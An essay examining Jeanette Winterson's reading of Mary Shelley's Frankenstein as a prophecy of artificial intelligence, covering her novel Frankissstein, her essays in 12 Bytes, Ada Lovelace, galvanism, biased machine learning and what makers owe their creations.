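# Jeanette Winterson on Mary Shelley's Frankenstein as the Founding Myth of Artificial Life

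## Shelley's novel and Winterson's two books

The British novelist Jeanette Winterson reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818) as an early message about artificial intelligence (AI). In her view, Shelley imagined a human making a new kind of intelligent life, and people today are the first who could really do it, so the story of a maker who abandons his work concerns them more than any earlier readers. She argues this in a novel, *Frankissstein* (2019), a book of essays, *12 Bytes* (2021), and interviews. "Founding myth" is a fair label for this view, but the phrase is not Winterson's. *Underground Manchester as urban palimpsest in Jeanette Winterson's Frankissstein* (2022), by the literary scholar Claire Wrobel, quotes the phrases "message in a bottle" and "closer to prophecy" from the essays.

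### The story of 1818

Shelley's novel has three narrators, whose stories sit one inside another. Robert Walton, an English explorer, writes to his sister from a ship in the Arctic ice. He takes aboard a half-frozen stranger, Victor Frankenstein, who tells him his life story. In the middle of Victor's account, the creature tells its own story.

Victor comes from Geneva and studies at Ingolstadt in Germany, where he learns how to give life to dead matter. Shelley never explains the method, and Victor refuses to pass it on. He gathers his materials from charnel houses, the dissecting room and the slaughterhouse, and he makes the body about eight feet tall because small parts slow him down. The work takes nearly two years. He expects a new species to bless him as its creator. One night in November, the creature opens its eyes. Victor has chosen its features for their beauty, but seeing them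 alive disgusts him so much that he runs out of the room. He falls asleep and wakes to find the creature at his bedside, making sounds he cannot understand, with one hand stretched out towards him. He runs again and spends the rest of the night in the courtyard. The next day he finds his rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. A fever then keeps him in bed for months, and when he recovers he does not look for the creature.

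The creature meanwhile begins with no knowledge and cannot even tell light, hunger, cold and noise apart. It learns what fire is by putting its hand in the embers. Villagers stone it, and it takes refuge in a hovel built against the wall of a cottage, where it can watch the family inside through a chink. These are the De Laceys, French exiles living in poverty: a blind father, his son Felix and his daughter Agatha. The creature gets nearly all of its education here, without the family's knowledge. It learns its first words (fire, milk, bread, wood) by matching sounds to things. When Safie, the woman Felix loves, arrives speaking no French, Felix gives her lessons, and the creature follows them from behind the wall. By its own account it learns faster than she does. Felix's textbook is Volney's *Ruins of Empires*, from which the creature picks up some history and a low opinion of human government.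 Later it finds a lost bag containing three more books, Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Plutarch's *Lives* and Goethe's *Sorrows of Werter*, and reads the Milton as a true history. It also finds Victor's journal in the pocket of the clothes it took from his rooms, and reads there how Victor made it and what he felt when he looked at it.

The creature is a good neighbour during this time. It stops stealing the family's food once it sees that they go hungry, and it cuts their firewood at night. About a year after it first wakes, it visits the blind father while the others are out, and he listens with sympathy. When the others come home, Agatha faints and Felix beats the creature with a stick. It is strong enough to kill him but does not. The family moves away in terror, and the creature burns down the empty cottage. On the road to Geneva it pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and the man who was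 with her shoots it.

Outside Geneva the creature comes across a small boy and tries to carry him off, hoping that a child might be too young to find it horrible. The boy is Victor's brother William, and when he gives his father's name, the creature strangles him. It plants a portrait William was wearing on Justine, a young servant of the family, who is convicted of the murder and executed. The creature finds Victor in the mountains, tells him everything it has been through and asks him to make it a mate, promising that it and its mate will go to the wilds of South America and never trouble anyone. Victor agrees and sets up a second laboratory in the Orkney Islands, but he changes his mind with the female half finished and tears her to pieces while the creature watches at the window.

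The creature kills Victor's closest friend, Henry Clerval, and then, on Victor's wedding night, his bride Elizabeth. Victor's father dies of the shock. Victor hunts the creature for months, across Russia and onto the polar ice, and the creature sometimes leaves marks to keep him on the trail. Victor dies on Walton's ship. The creature comes aboard, grieves over the body, and tells Walton that it will burn itself on a pyre in the far north. It then drifts away into the dark, and Shelley does not show its death.

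People often make two mistakes about Shelley's novel. The first is to call the creature Frankenstein, which is its maker's name. The creature has no name, and Victor calls it "wretch", "fiend" or "dæmon". The critic Elena Sheppard, in *Reanimating “Frankenstein”* (2019), a review of Winterson's novel, finds this correction tiresome, but she makes a smaller mistake herself by calling Victor a doctor when he is a student. The second mistake, which matters more here, is to remember the creature as a monster that can only grunt. That image owes a good deal to James Whale's 1931 film, which, as Wrobel notes, did much to fix how the story looks. Shelley's creature speaks French so well that old De Lacey takes it for a fellow countryman. Its narrative occupies most of a day, and Victor warns Walton about its eloquence. Reading the creature as a new intelligence depends on Shelley's version, since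 Whale's would hardly support it.

The 1818 first edition of the novel supports a case against careless makers better than Shelley's 1831 revision does. Ally Freeland, an editor of Marymount University's annotated *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, points out that in 1818 Victor's own pride is to blame for what happens, whereas in 1831 he is more at the mercy of fate or chance. The revision also dropped the lines from *Paradise Lost* on the original title page, in which Adam asks God whether he ever requested to be made.

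### Winterson and *Frankissstein*

Winterson, born in Manchester in 1959, made her name with *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* (1985), a first novel with no fantastic elements. Much of her later work uses fantasy to argue about gender, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Winterson, Jeanette*, and her characters often reappear in other centuries, sometimes with a different sex. *The Stone Gods* (2007) moves in this way between another planet, Easter Island and a near-future Earth. She received an OBE in 2006 and a CBE in 2018. Winterson drew on *Frankenstein* long before she became interested in AI. In *Boating for Beginners*, also from 1985, a pleasure-boat owner called Noah manufactures a God, in passages she based on the making of the creature. She used the story there to satirise religion, so AI is the second subject to which she has applied it.

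*Frankissstein* has three main first-person narrators, along with a few passages in the third person. Mary Shelley tells her own life from the summer of 1816 until after the death of her husband, the poet Percy Shelley, in 1822. A Mr. Wakefield writes from Bedlam, the London asylum, in a strand that begins in 1818, when the asylum has a patient named Frankenstein. Ry Shelley, a transgender doctor, tells the present-day story, set in Britain around the time of Brexit. Winterson does not always make it immediately clear who is speaking, and she repeats sentences across the strands. Mary and Ry both remark of the human heart that "any butcher will sell you one". In one scene Mary visits Victor Frankenstein, the man she invented, and he tells her that he is the monster she created. For Sheppard, the scene raises the question of whether a character exists once someone has written it. It also puts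 an author in Victor's position, because her creation returns to her with a complaint.

Winterson bases the present-day cast on a real gathering, giving most of the party a modern double. In the cold, wet summer of 1816 Mary, who was eighteen and not yet married, stayed near Lake Geneva with Percy Shelley and her stepsister Claire Clairmont. Lord Byron and his physician, John Polidori, were their neighbours. Byron proposed that they each write a ghost story, and Mary's grew into *Frankenstein*.

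| 1816 | Present day | The modern character |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | Ry Shelley | Transgender doctor, named Mary at birth, who supplies Victor Stein with body parts |
| Lord Byron | Ron Lord | Maker of sexbots, lifelike robots for sex |
| John Polidori | Polly D. | Reporter for *Vanity Fair* |
| Claire Clairmont | Claire | Devout woman who falls for Ron Lord |
| Percy Shelley | none | |
| Victor Frankenstein (Mary's invention) | Victor Stein | AI professor and Ry's lover |

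Sheppard writes that everyone in the older story has a mirror character, but Wrobel observes that Percy Shelley has none. Wrobel suggests that the creature's counterpart may be Ry, who has remade his own body, describes himself as something in between, and strikes Victor Stein as a sign of the future. If she is right, Ry doubles for both the author and the creature, and the creature's counterpart is a human being. No AI in the cast has a comparable role, so the comparison between the creature and AI, on which Winterson's whole reading depends, has to be made through what the characters say. They discuss ideas at length, and Sheppard, who admires the book, admits that the density of these ideas sometimes weighs it down.

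Stein, who works on machine learning and human augmentation, does most of the talking about AI. Machine learning means building a computer system by having it find patterns in data, instead of writing out its rules by hand. To make a program that recognises cats, engineers give it many thousands of labelled pictures and let it adjust itself until its answers are right. Stein has an official, privately funded laboratory at the University of Manchester and a secret one in the tunnels under the city, which were built with NATO money in the 1950s as part of a communications network meant to survive an atomic bomb. In the secret laboratory he hopes to revive the frozen brain of his mentor, the statistician I. J. Good (a real person, who died in 2009), and copy the mind out of it.

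### *12 Bytes* and its vocabulary

Stein is an excitable fictional character, so his speeches are weak evidence of what Winterson believes. The essays in *12 Bytes* are a better guide. In the introduction to the 2023 Penguin paperback, she explains how they came about. In 2009 she read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil looks forward to superintelligent machines and to humans who outgrow their biology. She read it a second time for the detail, then followed the subject for years out of interest. Every week she read *New Scientist*, *Wired* and the technology pages of the American press, and she used the *Economist* and the *Financial Times* to see where the money was going. She writes as a well-informed outsider and presents herself as one, calling herself a storyteller by trade.

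The title plays on a computing term. A bit, the smallest unit of data, is a 0 or a 1, and eight bits make a byte; Winterson's bytes are twelve essays. Each can be read alone, and she warns that they sometimes repeat one another. She calls her aim modest. She wants people who think they have little interest in AI, biotechnology or the big technology companies to find the stories engaging and sometimes frightening, and to see how they connect. She says the book is not a history of AI, though a good part of it is history. She comes from Lancashire, where the first great cotton mills were built about 250 years ago, and she wanted to know how the world got from those mills to the present, and why so few women go into computing. Her answers draw on religion, philosophy, myth and film, which is how Shelley's Gothic novel comes into the book.

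Winterson does not always use technical terms as specialists do. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. Winterson, as quoted by Wrobel, describes it as a "multitasking, thinking entity that will eventually become autonomous". This adds a prediction to the definition, since a system could in principle match human ability and still do only what people tell it to. *Superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human, which is different from AGI whether the gap between them is large or small. Winterson sometimes treats the two terms as interchangeable, and in the Penguin introduction she writes of "artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence" as what is sure to follow present AI.

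Winterson describes the *singularity* of Kurzweil's title as the point at which technological change becomes irreversible and alters the human species, because people merge with AI. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term in 1983, had in mind the more alarming prospect of machines so intelligent that humans could no longer understand the world around them. As Wrobel says, Winterson cares more about people merging with AI.

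The merging has two stages. A *transhuman* is a human whose body or mind technology has enhanced, for instance with smart implants, altered genes or artificial limbs. Winterson takes the idea from a 1957 essay by Julian Huxley, who thought that humanity could and should transcend itself. She uses *posthuman* for the next stage, when an intelligence can run on several materials and a biological body is only one option. In the novel, Stein pitches this to Ron Lord, saying that once the contents of a worn-out man are uploaded, he becomes a file that can go into a variety of new forms. Other writers define the posthuman differently. For Allen Porter, whom Wrobel also quotes, it is a being whose physical, mental and emotional capacities differ so radically from ours that it is no longer clearly human. A faithful copy of Ron Lord on a computer would be posthuman by Winterson's definition but might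 not be by Porter's, since he would think and feel much as he did before.

An AI that began as a machine and never had a human body fits neither stage. Winterson regards it as a new, non-biological life-form that people will have to live alongside, whereas most engineers would call it a tool. She also dislikes the word "artificial", and in the introduction she proposes that the A in AI should stand for "alternative" because, she argues, human intelligence has brought the planet to the edge of war and climate breakdown and could use help.

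## Why Winterson reads Frankenstein as a prophecy of AI

Winterson sets out her argument in the first pages of "Love(Lace) Actually", the opening essay of *12 Bytes*. Shelley, she argues, imagined a human who builds a new, intelligent being. Shelley wrote at the start of what Winterson calls the Machine Age, which began with the Industrial Revolution, and sensed that machines would change what it is to be human. People today build intelligence out of code, and their creations depend on electricity, as Winterson thinks the creature did. Winterson concludes that today's readers are the first since 1818 to start making new forms of life themselves, and the first whose own position the book describes.

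Winterson also makes the case in interviews, some more boldly than others. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Frankissstein’ author Jeanette Winterson gives new life to the monster* (2019), she calls Shelley's novel a message in a bottle, "waiting for the right people to find it". In *Jeanette Winterson and Mark O’Connell on the Future of Humanity* (2019), a conversation with a writer who has reported on transhumanists, she says that people can now read it "not as gothic horror but as contemporary reality". She makes her boldest claim in CCCB Lab's *Jeanette Winterson*, saying that Shelley "wrote it thinking of us".

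The image of a message in a bottle does not imply that Shelley knew who would read her, whereas the Barcelona version credits her with having today's readers in mind. How Winterson came to the idea favours the first, more modest claim. She told Kirkus Reviews that *Frankenstein* frightened her to death when she was 21. She connected it with AI only when she reread it much later, when she was already obsessed with robots.

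### Older stories of made beings

The first step fits Shelley's text well, since the creature reasons, argues and reads Milton. In *Frankissstein*, Ry tells Claire that Shelley's book was a vision of "the first non-human intelligence". SuperSummary quotes Claire's reply, "What about angels?" Ry could answer that no human made the angels, but several older stories do have human makers.

The best known is the Jewish legend of the golem. In the Talmud, a sage named Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. In later versions a rabbi shapes the golem from clay and wakes it with letters, often by writing the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. Rubbing out the first letter leaves the word for "dead", and the golem stops. Controlling a golem with letters is closer to programming than anything Victor does, and people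 who worked on computers noticed the resemblance. The mathematician Norbert Wiener called his 1964 book on learning machines *God & Golem, Inc.*, and in 1965 the scholar Gershom Scholem named a new Israeli computer Golem Aleph. But the golem usually cannot speak, and in most versions the danger is that it follows orders too literally or grows too strong. Shelley's creature has wishes of its own and can argue for them, which makes it the better model for an AI that is more than a tool.

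Shelley's subtitle points to another rival, Prometheus. Ciompi (2022), in *The Future of Humans in a Post-Human World*, recalls that Ovid's Prometheus makes man from clay. But Prometheus is a Titan, and he makes ordinary humans. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", came a century after Shelley's novel, too late to be the founding myth, but it matches the AI industry better. In the play, a company mass-produces robots for profit. Keane (2025), replying to Winterson's essays in the lecture *A Dozen More Bytes*, retells how the robots crush their makers and set up their own government.

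O'Connell tells Winterson that, as fantasy, none of this is new, and that the alchemists were at it centuries ago. He is right that the dream is old, but Shelley changed the method. Victor reads the alchemists as a boy but succeeds only after studying chemistry and anatomy at a university, and he needs no god or sacred word. That is a good reason to call *Frankenstein* "arguably the first-ever science fiction novel", as *Ian Mond Reviews Frankissstein by Jeanette Winterson* (Mond, 2019) does. Winterson can also defend the claim that *Frankenstein* came first, provided she limits it to stories in which a person makes a mind by scientific means.

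### The Machine Age and Ada Lovelace

The second step is harder to find in the novel. Victor works alone and by hand, in a room at the top of a house, with a candle. The story has no factories and hardly any machines. The evidence that Shelley was thinking about industry comes from her surroundings. English weavers were smashing mechanical frames when she was in her teens, and Byron defended them in his first speech in the House of Lords in 1812. Winterson's fictional Mary is much more explicit than the real one. In the extract in Penguin's *Frankissstein* (2020), she feels that the world is "at the start of something new" and calls herself an inventor of dreams, though not of machines. Winterson wrote those lines, so they are not evidence about Shelley.

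Perhaps this is why "Love(Lace) Actually" pairs Shelley with Ada Lovelace. According to the Australian Book Review, Winterson calls the two women "flares flung across time". Lovelace, born in 1815, was Byron's daughter. He left England for good in 1816, the year of the ghost stories at Lake Geneva, and never saw her again. Her mother hired mathematics tutors to keep her from becoming a poet. At seventeen Lovelace went to a party given by the inventor Charles Babbage, who had a working section of his Difference Engine in the drawing room. He had persuaded the government to give him £17,000 for this hand-cranked calculating machine, which was meant to print tables for sailors and engineers. Babbage then designed, but never built, a more general machine called the Analytical Engine, which would take its instructions from punched cards like those of the Jacquard loom. In 1843 Lovelace published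 notes on the design, including a step-by-step method for using the machine to calculate a series of numbers. Winterson calls her the world's first computer programmer, though some historians give that title to Babbage.

Shelley describes a made mind but keeps the method secret. Winterson pairs her with Lovelace, who describes a method without a creature. She puts Victor's wish to give life to lifeless matter beside Lovelace's remark that the engine could work something out before any human head or hands had done so. The two women never met, so Winterson invents a meeting, which The Independent's *Frankissstein by Jeanette Winterson review* calls "a smart closing encounter". She was not the first to give Lovelace this sort of role. *A Network or a Line*, an essay on feminism and technology, discusses two works from 1997 in which Lovelace links the past with the future, Lynn Hershman's film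 *Conceiving Ada* and Sadie Plant's book *Zeros + Ones*.

Lovelace is nonetheless an awkward prophet of AI, because she wrote in her notes that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing named this objection after her in 1950 and argued against it in the same article in which he proposed his test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The introduction to *12 Bytes* credits Lovelace with inspiring the test. There is some truth in this, but she inspired it partly by holding a view that Turing disputed.

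### How much electricity is in the book

Winterson writes that Victor builds the creature from body parts and electricity. The 1818 text has one clear scene about electricity. Victor, aged about fifteen, sees lightning destroy an oak, and his father explains the lightning, builds a small electrical machine and flies a kite to draw the "fluid" from the clouds. When the creature wakes several chapters later, Shelley does not mention electricity. Seven Circumstances' *Frankissstein* (2020) reproduces a page of Shelley's manuscript, in which Victor gathers the "instruments of life" to put a "spark of being" into the body. The spark may be electrical or a figure of speech.

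In the 1831 revision, a visiting man of science replaces the father and talks about galvanism, the use of electric current to make dead muscle move. Luigi Galvani had done this with frogs' legs, and in 1803 his nephew Giovanni Aldini did it in London with the body of a hanged murderer. Shelley's new introduction of 1831 also mentions galvanism and describes a waking dream in which "some powerful engine" brings the body to life. James Whale's film later filled the laboratory with generators and electric arcs, and the New Statesman can now call the creature "lightning-born" without surprising anyone. Wrobel regards the influence of galvanism on the novel as well documented, so Winterson's inference is reasonable, but she presents it as part of the plot.

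The likeness would be weak even if she were right. A computer needs electric current for as long as it runs, but the creature, once awake, lives on berries and acorns like any other animal. Its brain presumably works by chemistry, which is how Winterson herself distinguishes brains from computers. Lovelace's engine would have calculated with brass wheels and no electricity. The creature and an AI are alike in that somebody assembled each of them and each then learned. Winterson's third step would be stronger if she based it on that similarity.

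### The principle of life

A quarrel about what makes a body alive is a better link with the science of the time. Winterson told Publishers Weekly that the big question of the day was "whence proceeds the principle of life?", and Victor asks himself almost exactly this before he begins his experiments. In 1814 the surgeon John Abernethy argued in lectures at London's Royal College of Surgeons that life was something added to the body, a subtle substance comparable to electricity. He thought this made it easier to believe in a soul. His former pupil William Lawrence, who was also Percy Shelley's doctor, answered in 1816 that life was simply the working of an organised body, with nothing added. Lawrence published a fuller version in 1819 but withdrew the book because of fierce accusations of atheism.

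Winterson says that Shelley attended a lecture at which a doctor denied the existence of the soul. The doctor sounds like Lawrence, but the claim is hard to check because Shelley's journal for those months is lost. She certainly knew of the question, but in her 1831 introduction she recalls only listening to Byron and Percy discuss the principle of life at the lake.

The same disagreement runs through arguments about whether a mind needs a body. In *Frankissstein*, Byron tells Mary that what matters is the "life-spark", which he takes to be male, and not "the container". Victor Stein's plan to copy a mind out of a frozen brain relies on the same division, which puts him on Abernethy's side. Lawrence's view can support either answer to the question of whether machines could think. If only living tissue can think, software never will. If any suitably organised matter can think, silicon may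 serve as well as flesh. Philosophers call this second position functionalism, and Winterson needs something like it when she looks forward to "intelligence without a specific or permanent form", a phrase quoted in the Sydney Review of Books.

Shelley's story only partly supports Winterson's reading. The creature's mind arises from matter without an added soul, but it never exists apart from a body, and that body causes most of the creature's trouble. Only old De Lacey, who is blind, judges the creature by its words, and he does so for just a few minutes. People who meet an AI as text or a voice are all in De Lacey's position.

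### A transhuman creature

Winterson also reads the creature as an early transhuman. In passages of *12 Bytes* that Wrobel quotes, she describes it as "swifter and stronger than biological humans" and able to withstand cold and hunger, and she writes that its capacity to learn "would now be understood as cognitive enhancement". Shelley's text supports the physical details, since the creature says that it is more agile than people, can live on coarser food and suffers less from heat and cold. The term "transhuman" fits less well, because a transhuman starts out as a human and the creature never was one. The creature is also entirely biological, though Winterson contrasts it with "biological humans".

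Winterson seems to want the creature to stand for both the enhanced human and the new being made from scratch. She calls the novel "closer to prophecy" because she expects intelligent systems both to merge with people and to work alongside them. But the creature has a different descendant in each future, and Wrobel's suggestion that it is Ry fits only a future of enhanced humans. Stein lectures on three stages of life, in which life is first shaped by evolution, then partly designs itself, and finally designs itself completely. Ry, who chose to alter his body, is ahead of the rest of the species. Wrobel adds that he is "monstrous" in an old sense, a mixture that falls between categories, and like the creature he meets violence for it.

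There are good reasons to doubt that Ry matches the creature. Ciompi's list of doubles pairs Ry with Mary Shelley, and Winterson told CCCB Lab that she was reviving Mary when she gave her new character "a self-produced body". The main difference is that the creature had no say in its making, while Ry takes Victor's role in making himself and is more careful than Victor was.

### Flesh, software and what "prophecy" can mean

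Keane attacks the fourth step, that people are now making new life. He thinks humans habitually project their hopes and fears onto things they have built, and that *Frankenstein* is one result. People should stop talking about "AI" as if it were one thing, let alone a person, he argues, because a thermostat, a war game and a hologram pop star have little in common, and the largest technology companies profit from the confusion. The creature is a single individual whom one student made once, in secret. Victor sets up a second laboratory to make it a mate, then destroys her because he dreads a new race spreading over the earth. An AI is software that a company's staff build and revise, and anyone with the files can run a thousand copies.

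If "life-form" is meant literally, biology has a better claim than AI. In 2010 Craig Venter's team in the United States put a genome they had synthesised into a bacterial cell, which then lived and divided. But Winterson's case for artificial intelligence has become stronger since she made it. Devers (2019) reports in *Weird science* that her evidence in 2019 that the robots had arrived was Sophia, a humanoid with about fifty facial expressions. Keane points out that *12 Bytes* came before ChatGPT. Readers who now talk to machines every day can see what she meant more easily than her first readers could.

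Whether this makes Shelley a prophet depends on what the word means. If it means that she foresaw AI, the evidence is against it. In the preface to the first edition, Percy, writing in her voice, denied "the remotest degree of serious faith" in the story's central event. Her novel set in the twenty-first century, *The Last Man* (1826), has a plague and passenger balloons but no artificial beings. If it means that her book helped to bring AI about, the case is slightly stronger. Isaac Asimov wrote his robot stories partly against what he called the "Frankenstein complex", the fear that machines will turn on their makers, but that is influence on how people talk about AI. Booker Horror's *Imagining the End of Capitalism* shrewdly remarks that Shelley's novel might not be an obvious forerunner of AI research without Winterson's reworking of it. Lovelace, through Turing, has a stronger claim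 to have influenced the field.

The evidence does support the remaining claim, that Frankenstein resembles the story of AI. In the novel, a gifted maker produces a mind that learns for itself, but he does not understand what he has made and cannot take it back. Shelley's novel is not unique in resembling AI, since the golem and Čapek's robots do too, in other respects.

The best defence of Winterson's reading is that a prophecy can be a warning rather than a prediction. She grew up in a Pentecostal family, hearing the Bible, whose prophets mostly warn. When Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people heed him and mend their ways, so God spares the city and the prediction fails. By that standard, it hardly matters that Shelley knew nothing of code or that her creature was flesh. Her warning depends on her being right about the maker, who spends nearly two years bringing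 the creature to life without thinking about what he will do once it is alive.

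## The rejected creature and what makers owe

In Winterson's account, Victor neither names nor teaches the creature after bringing it to life, and nobody loves it. In her conversation with O'Connell, she turns the first two failures into instructions for people who build AI: "we need to name" and "we need to educate". She is less direct about love, which she says "comes off badly" in Shelley's novel because the creature disrupts every important relationship in it. She adds that "the monster isn't allowed love either", but does not say who should have loved it.

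The creature's missing name probably matters least, since the creature asks Victor for a good deal but never for a name. Shelley enjoyed the omission. When the playbill for an 1823 stage version printed only a dash for the part, she called it a rather good way of naming the unnameable. A name would mainly have put pressure on Victor, who could hardly have introduced the creature to anyone without admitting that he had made it.

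The creature is educated by the De Laceys and by books it finds in a lost bag, and at first the education serves it well. It is articulate, well read and full of goodwill when it knocks at the cottage door, so the lack of a teacher cannot explain its ruin. Some of what it learns even makes it more dangerous. It credits "the lessons of Felix, and the sanguinary laws of man" with teaching it to frame Justine by planting on her the portrait it took from William.

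Winterson's third failure is the lack of love, which is also what the creature complains of. After watching a family through a crack for months, it knows that no father looked after it and no mother smiled at it. This failure therefore explains more of the story than the two Winterson turned into instructions.

Victor is an awkward case for all three. He has a name, indulgent parents and a university education, and he still does terrible harm, so good parents do not guarantee good children in Shelley's novel. The one fault he finds in his upbringing is that his father dismissed the alchemist Cornelius Agrippa without explaining that modern science had replaced him. Victor thinks a proper explanation might have saved him. Hageman (2013), in *Dismembering the Cautionary Cliché*, points out that Victor cannot say whether the "fatal impulse" came from inside him or from outside.

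### From Wollstonecraft to biased data

In *12 Bytes*, Winterson says it is no coincidence that Victor leaves the creature to teach itself, and she explains this through the history of women's education. Shelley's mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, had argued for women's education in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792). Women who wanted Latin, Greek, mathematics or science generally had to teach themselves what their brothers learned at school, and people warned them that serious study would make them mad or ill. Augustus De Morgan, one of Ada Lovelace's tutors, thought her his most gifted pupil but still worried that too much mathematics would damage her health.

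Shelley's life and her book both offer support for this. She had little formal schooling and learned a great deal from her father's library. In the 1818 text, when Victor leaves for England, Elizabeth regrets that she does not have the same chance to cultivate her understanding. But the lessons the creature overhears are ones Felix gives to a woman, Safie. Her mother taught her to aspire to "higher powers of intellect", which makes her the nearest thing in the novel to a pupil of Wollstonecraft's. The creature has to listen from the other side of the wall because of its face.

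Winterson then moves from the creature's schooling to machine learning, which is how "our self-created intelligent life will learn". At present, she tells O'Connell, it is "misogynist, racist, sexist", and people make this worse by believing that machines are objective. A system that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudices of whoever made them. Amazon trained an experimental program for ranking job applicants on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 its engineers had noticed that the program, though nobody had told it to prefer men, marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The company later abandoned the program.

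Victor taught the creature nothing, whereas Amazon's engineers gave their program plenty to learn from and it learned the wrong thing. Winterson doesn't distinguish these failures, though Shelley's novel offers a closer parallel to machine learning than the one Winterson uses. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first from enormous quantities of text that people wrote for each other, much as the creature learns from lessons meant for Safie and from books somebody dropped in a wood. The creature takes *Paradise Lost* for a true history because nobody tells it otherwise.

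Her remedy is vaguer than her complaint. Machine learning must be "more than data processing", she told Publishers Weekly, and machines "will have to learn what it is to be human". But a machine trained on prejudiced hiring records would already be learning something fairly accurate about humans. "We are devils and angels," she told the Los Angeles Times, giving the atomic bomb as her example of the devilish side. A machine that learned accurately from humans would learn both sides, so somebody has to decide what it should copy and correct it when it copies the rest. People are not reliably good at this even with children. Guillermo del Toro, who directed a 2025 film of *Frankenstein*, said in an interview replayed by WBUR (2025) that no generation in history "was raised right".

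### Misery and murder

The creature makes its own case when it meets Victor in the mountains: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." The Australian Book Review notes that this argument forces Victor to acknowledge his responsibility as a creator. He also decides that "I ought to render him happy before I complained of his wickedness".

The creature is pleading for a mate, so it has reason to exaggerate. But its speech reaches the reader through Victor, who hates the creature and has corrected Walton's notes. Victor has little reason to invent a strong argument against himself, so his report is fairly good evidence that the creature made it. The events also support the creature's account, since it harms nobody for more than a year after it wakes, while villagers stone it and Felix beats it.

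The murders are harder to excuse. The creature pulls the girl out of the river after the De Laceys have rejected it, so it could still behave well despite its misery. None of its four victims had wronged it, and it kills Clerval and Elizabeth because Victor loves them. It tells Walton over Victor's body that it was "the slave, not the master" of its impulse, but also that it abhors itself, which would make little sense if it believed it had no choice.

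The creature's misery explains the murders but does not excuse them. Winterson's reading can still hold if the creature is guilty, because it requires only that decent treatment would probably have prevented the deaths and that Victor could have seen this if he had not left the room.

### Who failed the creature

Percy Shelley was one of the first people to draw this moral, in a review that the *Athenaeum* printed ten years after his death, on 10 November 1832 according to Lit Hub. "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked," he wrote. He thought the creature's crimes followed "inevitably" from their causes, which is a stronger claim than the story proves. He blamed society at large for singling out one social being and excluding it, and his moral leaves out Victor's flight from the bedroom.

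The Irish Times attributes much the same view to Winterson. Her interviewer wrote in late 2023 that the problem was society's response to the monster, not the monster itself. That sentence directly follows Winterson's remark that humans frighten her more than technology does, but it is outside quotation marks and reads as the interviewer's gloss. In her own remarks on naming and educating, Winterson blames Victor. Those remarks better fit the Kirkus Reviews description, also in the journalist's words, that she "is more interested in the scientist than the monster".

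The French sociologist Bruno Latour also blamed the maker. In his 2012 essay "Love Your Monsters", he argued that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, not inventing it, and that "we must care for our technologies as we do our children" (quoted in The New Atlantis). Latour (2015) later explained that the *Breakthrough Journal* had excerpted the piece from a long book review and chosen the title. He was writing about ecology and had in mind people on the left and right who recoil from the environmental mess they helped to make. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* applied his argument to genetically modified crops.

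The Australian writer Clive Hamilton objected that the plot would have to change before it could serve as a parable for ecology. In his version, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, Victor is only a nervous assistant, and the real maker is his chemistry professor, Waldman, who glories in the monster and does not run away. The objection is a good one, because Latour treats abandonment as the great danger, but vanity can also make a maker stay.

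By November 2026 newspaper and magazine writers were applying the story to AI. Patricca (2026), in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, traces everything that goes wrong to Victor's walking away, and adds, "We are Victor now." Eleven days later Luzzi (2026), in *AI’s Frankenstein Moment*, argued in *Time* that Shelley's novel can help people understand and deal with AI. Winterson uses "we" as Patricca does when she says that "we" will make a new life-form. This "we" includes everyone, but very few people have ever trained a large AI model, and those few can easily pass on a duty that everyone shares.

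### The mate

The Star's *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein’s fateful mistake?* (2025) gives the purest version of the abandonment reading. It argues that Shelley's lesson is "don't walk away from what you create", and that the choice that matters "comes after creation, not before". The second claim does not fit the episode of the mate, in which Victor makes the crucial choice before she is brought to life.

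With the mate half finished, Victor starts to consider the consequences, which he had not done when he made the first creature at Ingolstadt. The mate might be worse than the first. She has not agreed to live in South America, since she did not exist when the first creature made that bargain. The two might loathe each other, or they might have children, and he asks whether he has any right, for his own benefit, to inflict such a race on "everlasting generations".

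On his deathbed, Victor defends to Walton his decision to destroy the creature's mate. He says that, having made a rational creature, he was "bound towards him" to secure the creature's happiness as far as he could, but that he had a greater duty to his fellow humans because more happiness and misery were at stake. The argument is respectable, but Victor is a poor person to make it. He stayed silent at Justine's trial although he was sure she was innocent, and he told no magistrate about the creature until Elizabeth was dead. Warning people would have harmed the creature much less than destroying its mate did. Winterson's list of Victor's failures omits his failure to warn them.

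### Care and upbringing

Victor's distinction is useful for AI, with one adjustment. A maker may owe care to the system itself, and does owe everyone else a system that somebody has brought up properly.

The first duty exists only if the system can be wronged, which means that things can go well or badly from its own point of view. Shelley's creature qualifies, since it feels cold, pain and loneliness. Whether any AI qualifies is an open question, and Winterson's novel and interview give evidence both ways. Murad (2019), reviewing *Frankissstein*, quotes from it the thought that suffering is "the mark of the soul" and that machines do not suffer. Stein concedes in the novel that machine intelligence is not conscious at present. Yet in the interview with The Irish Times, Winterson called AI a "highly sophisticated" tool but also said it was "likely to become sentient in some way". If she is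 right on both counts, nobody owes AI love yet, because a tool cannot be lonely, but somebody may owe it love before long.

The Bedlam scene in *Frankissstein*, in which Mary Shelley meets a man who says he is Victor Frankenstein, shows how hard it would be to tell the maker from the creature. In the passage quoted in Gürova's *Winterson's Frankissstein*, his first request is "Unmake me". He says he should have died on the ice, but there was an error, and now "I cannot die because I have never lived". According to SuperSummary, he also says that he and his monster are the same, and warns that it will wreak havoc on humanity if she does not unmake him. Yet he also believes that the monster is at large and hunting him, and he sees it in the yard when nobody else can.

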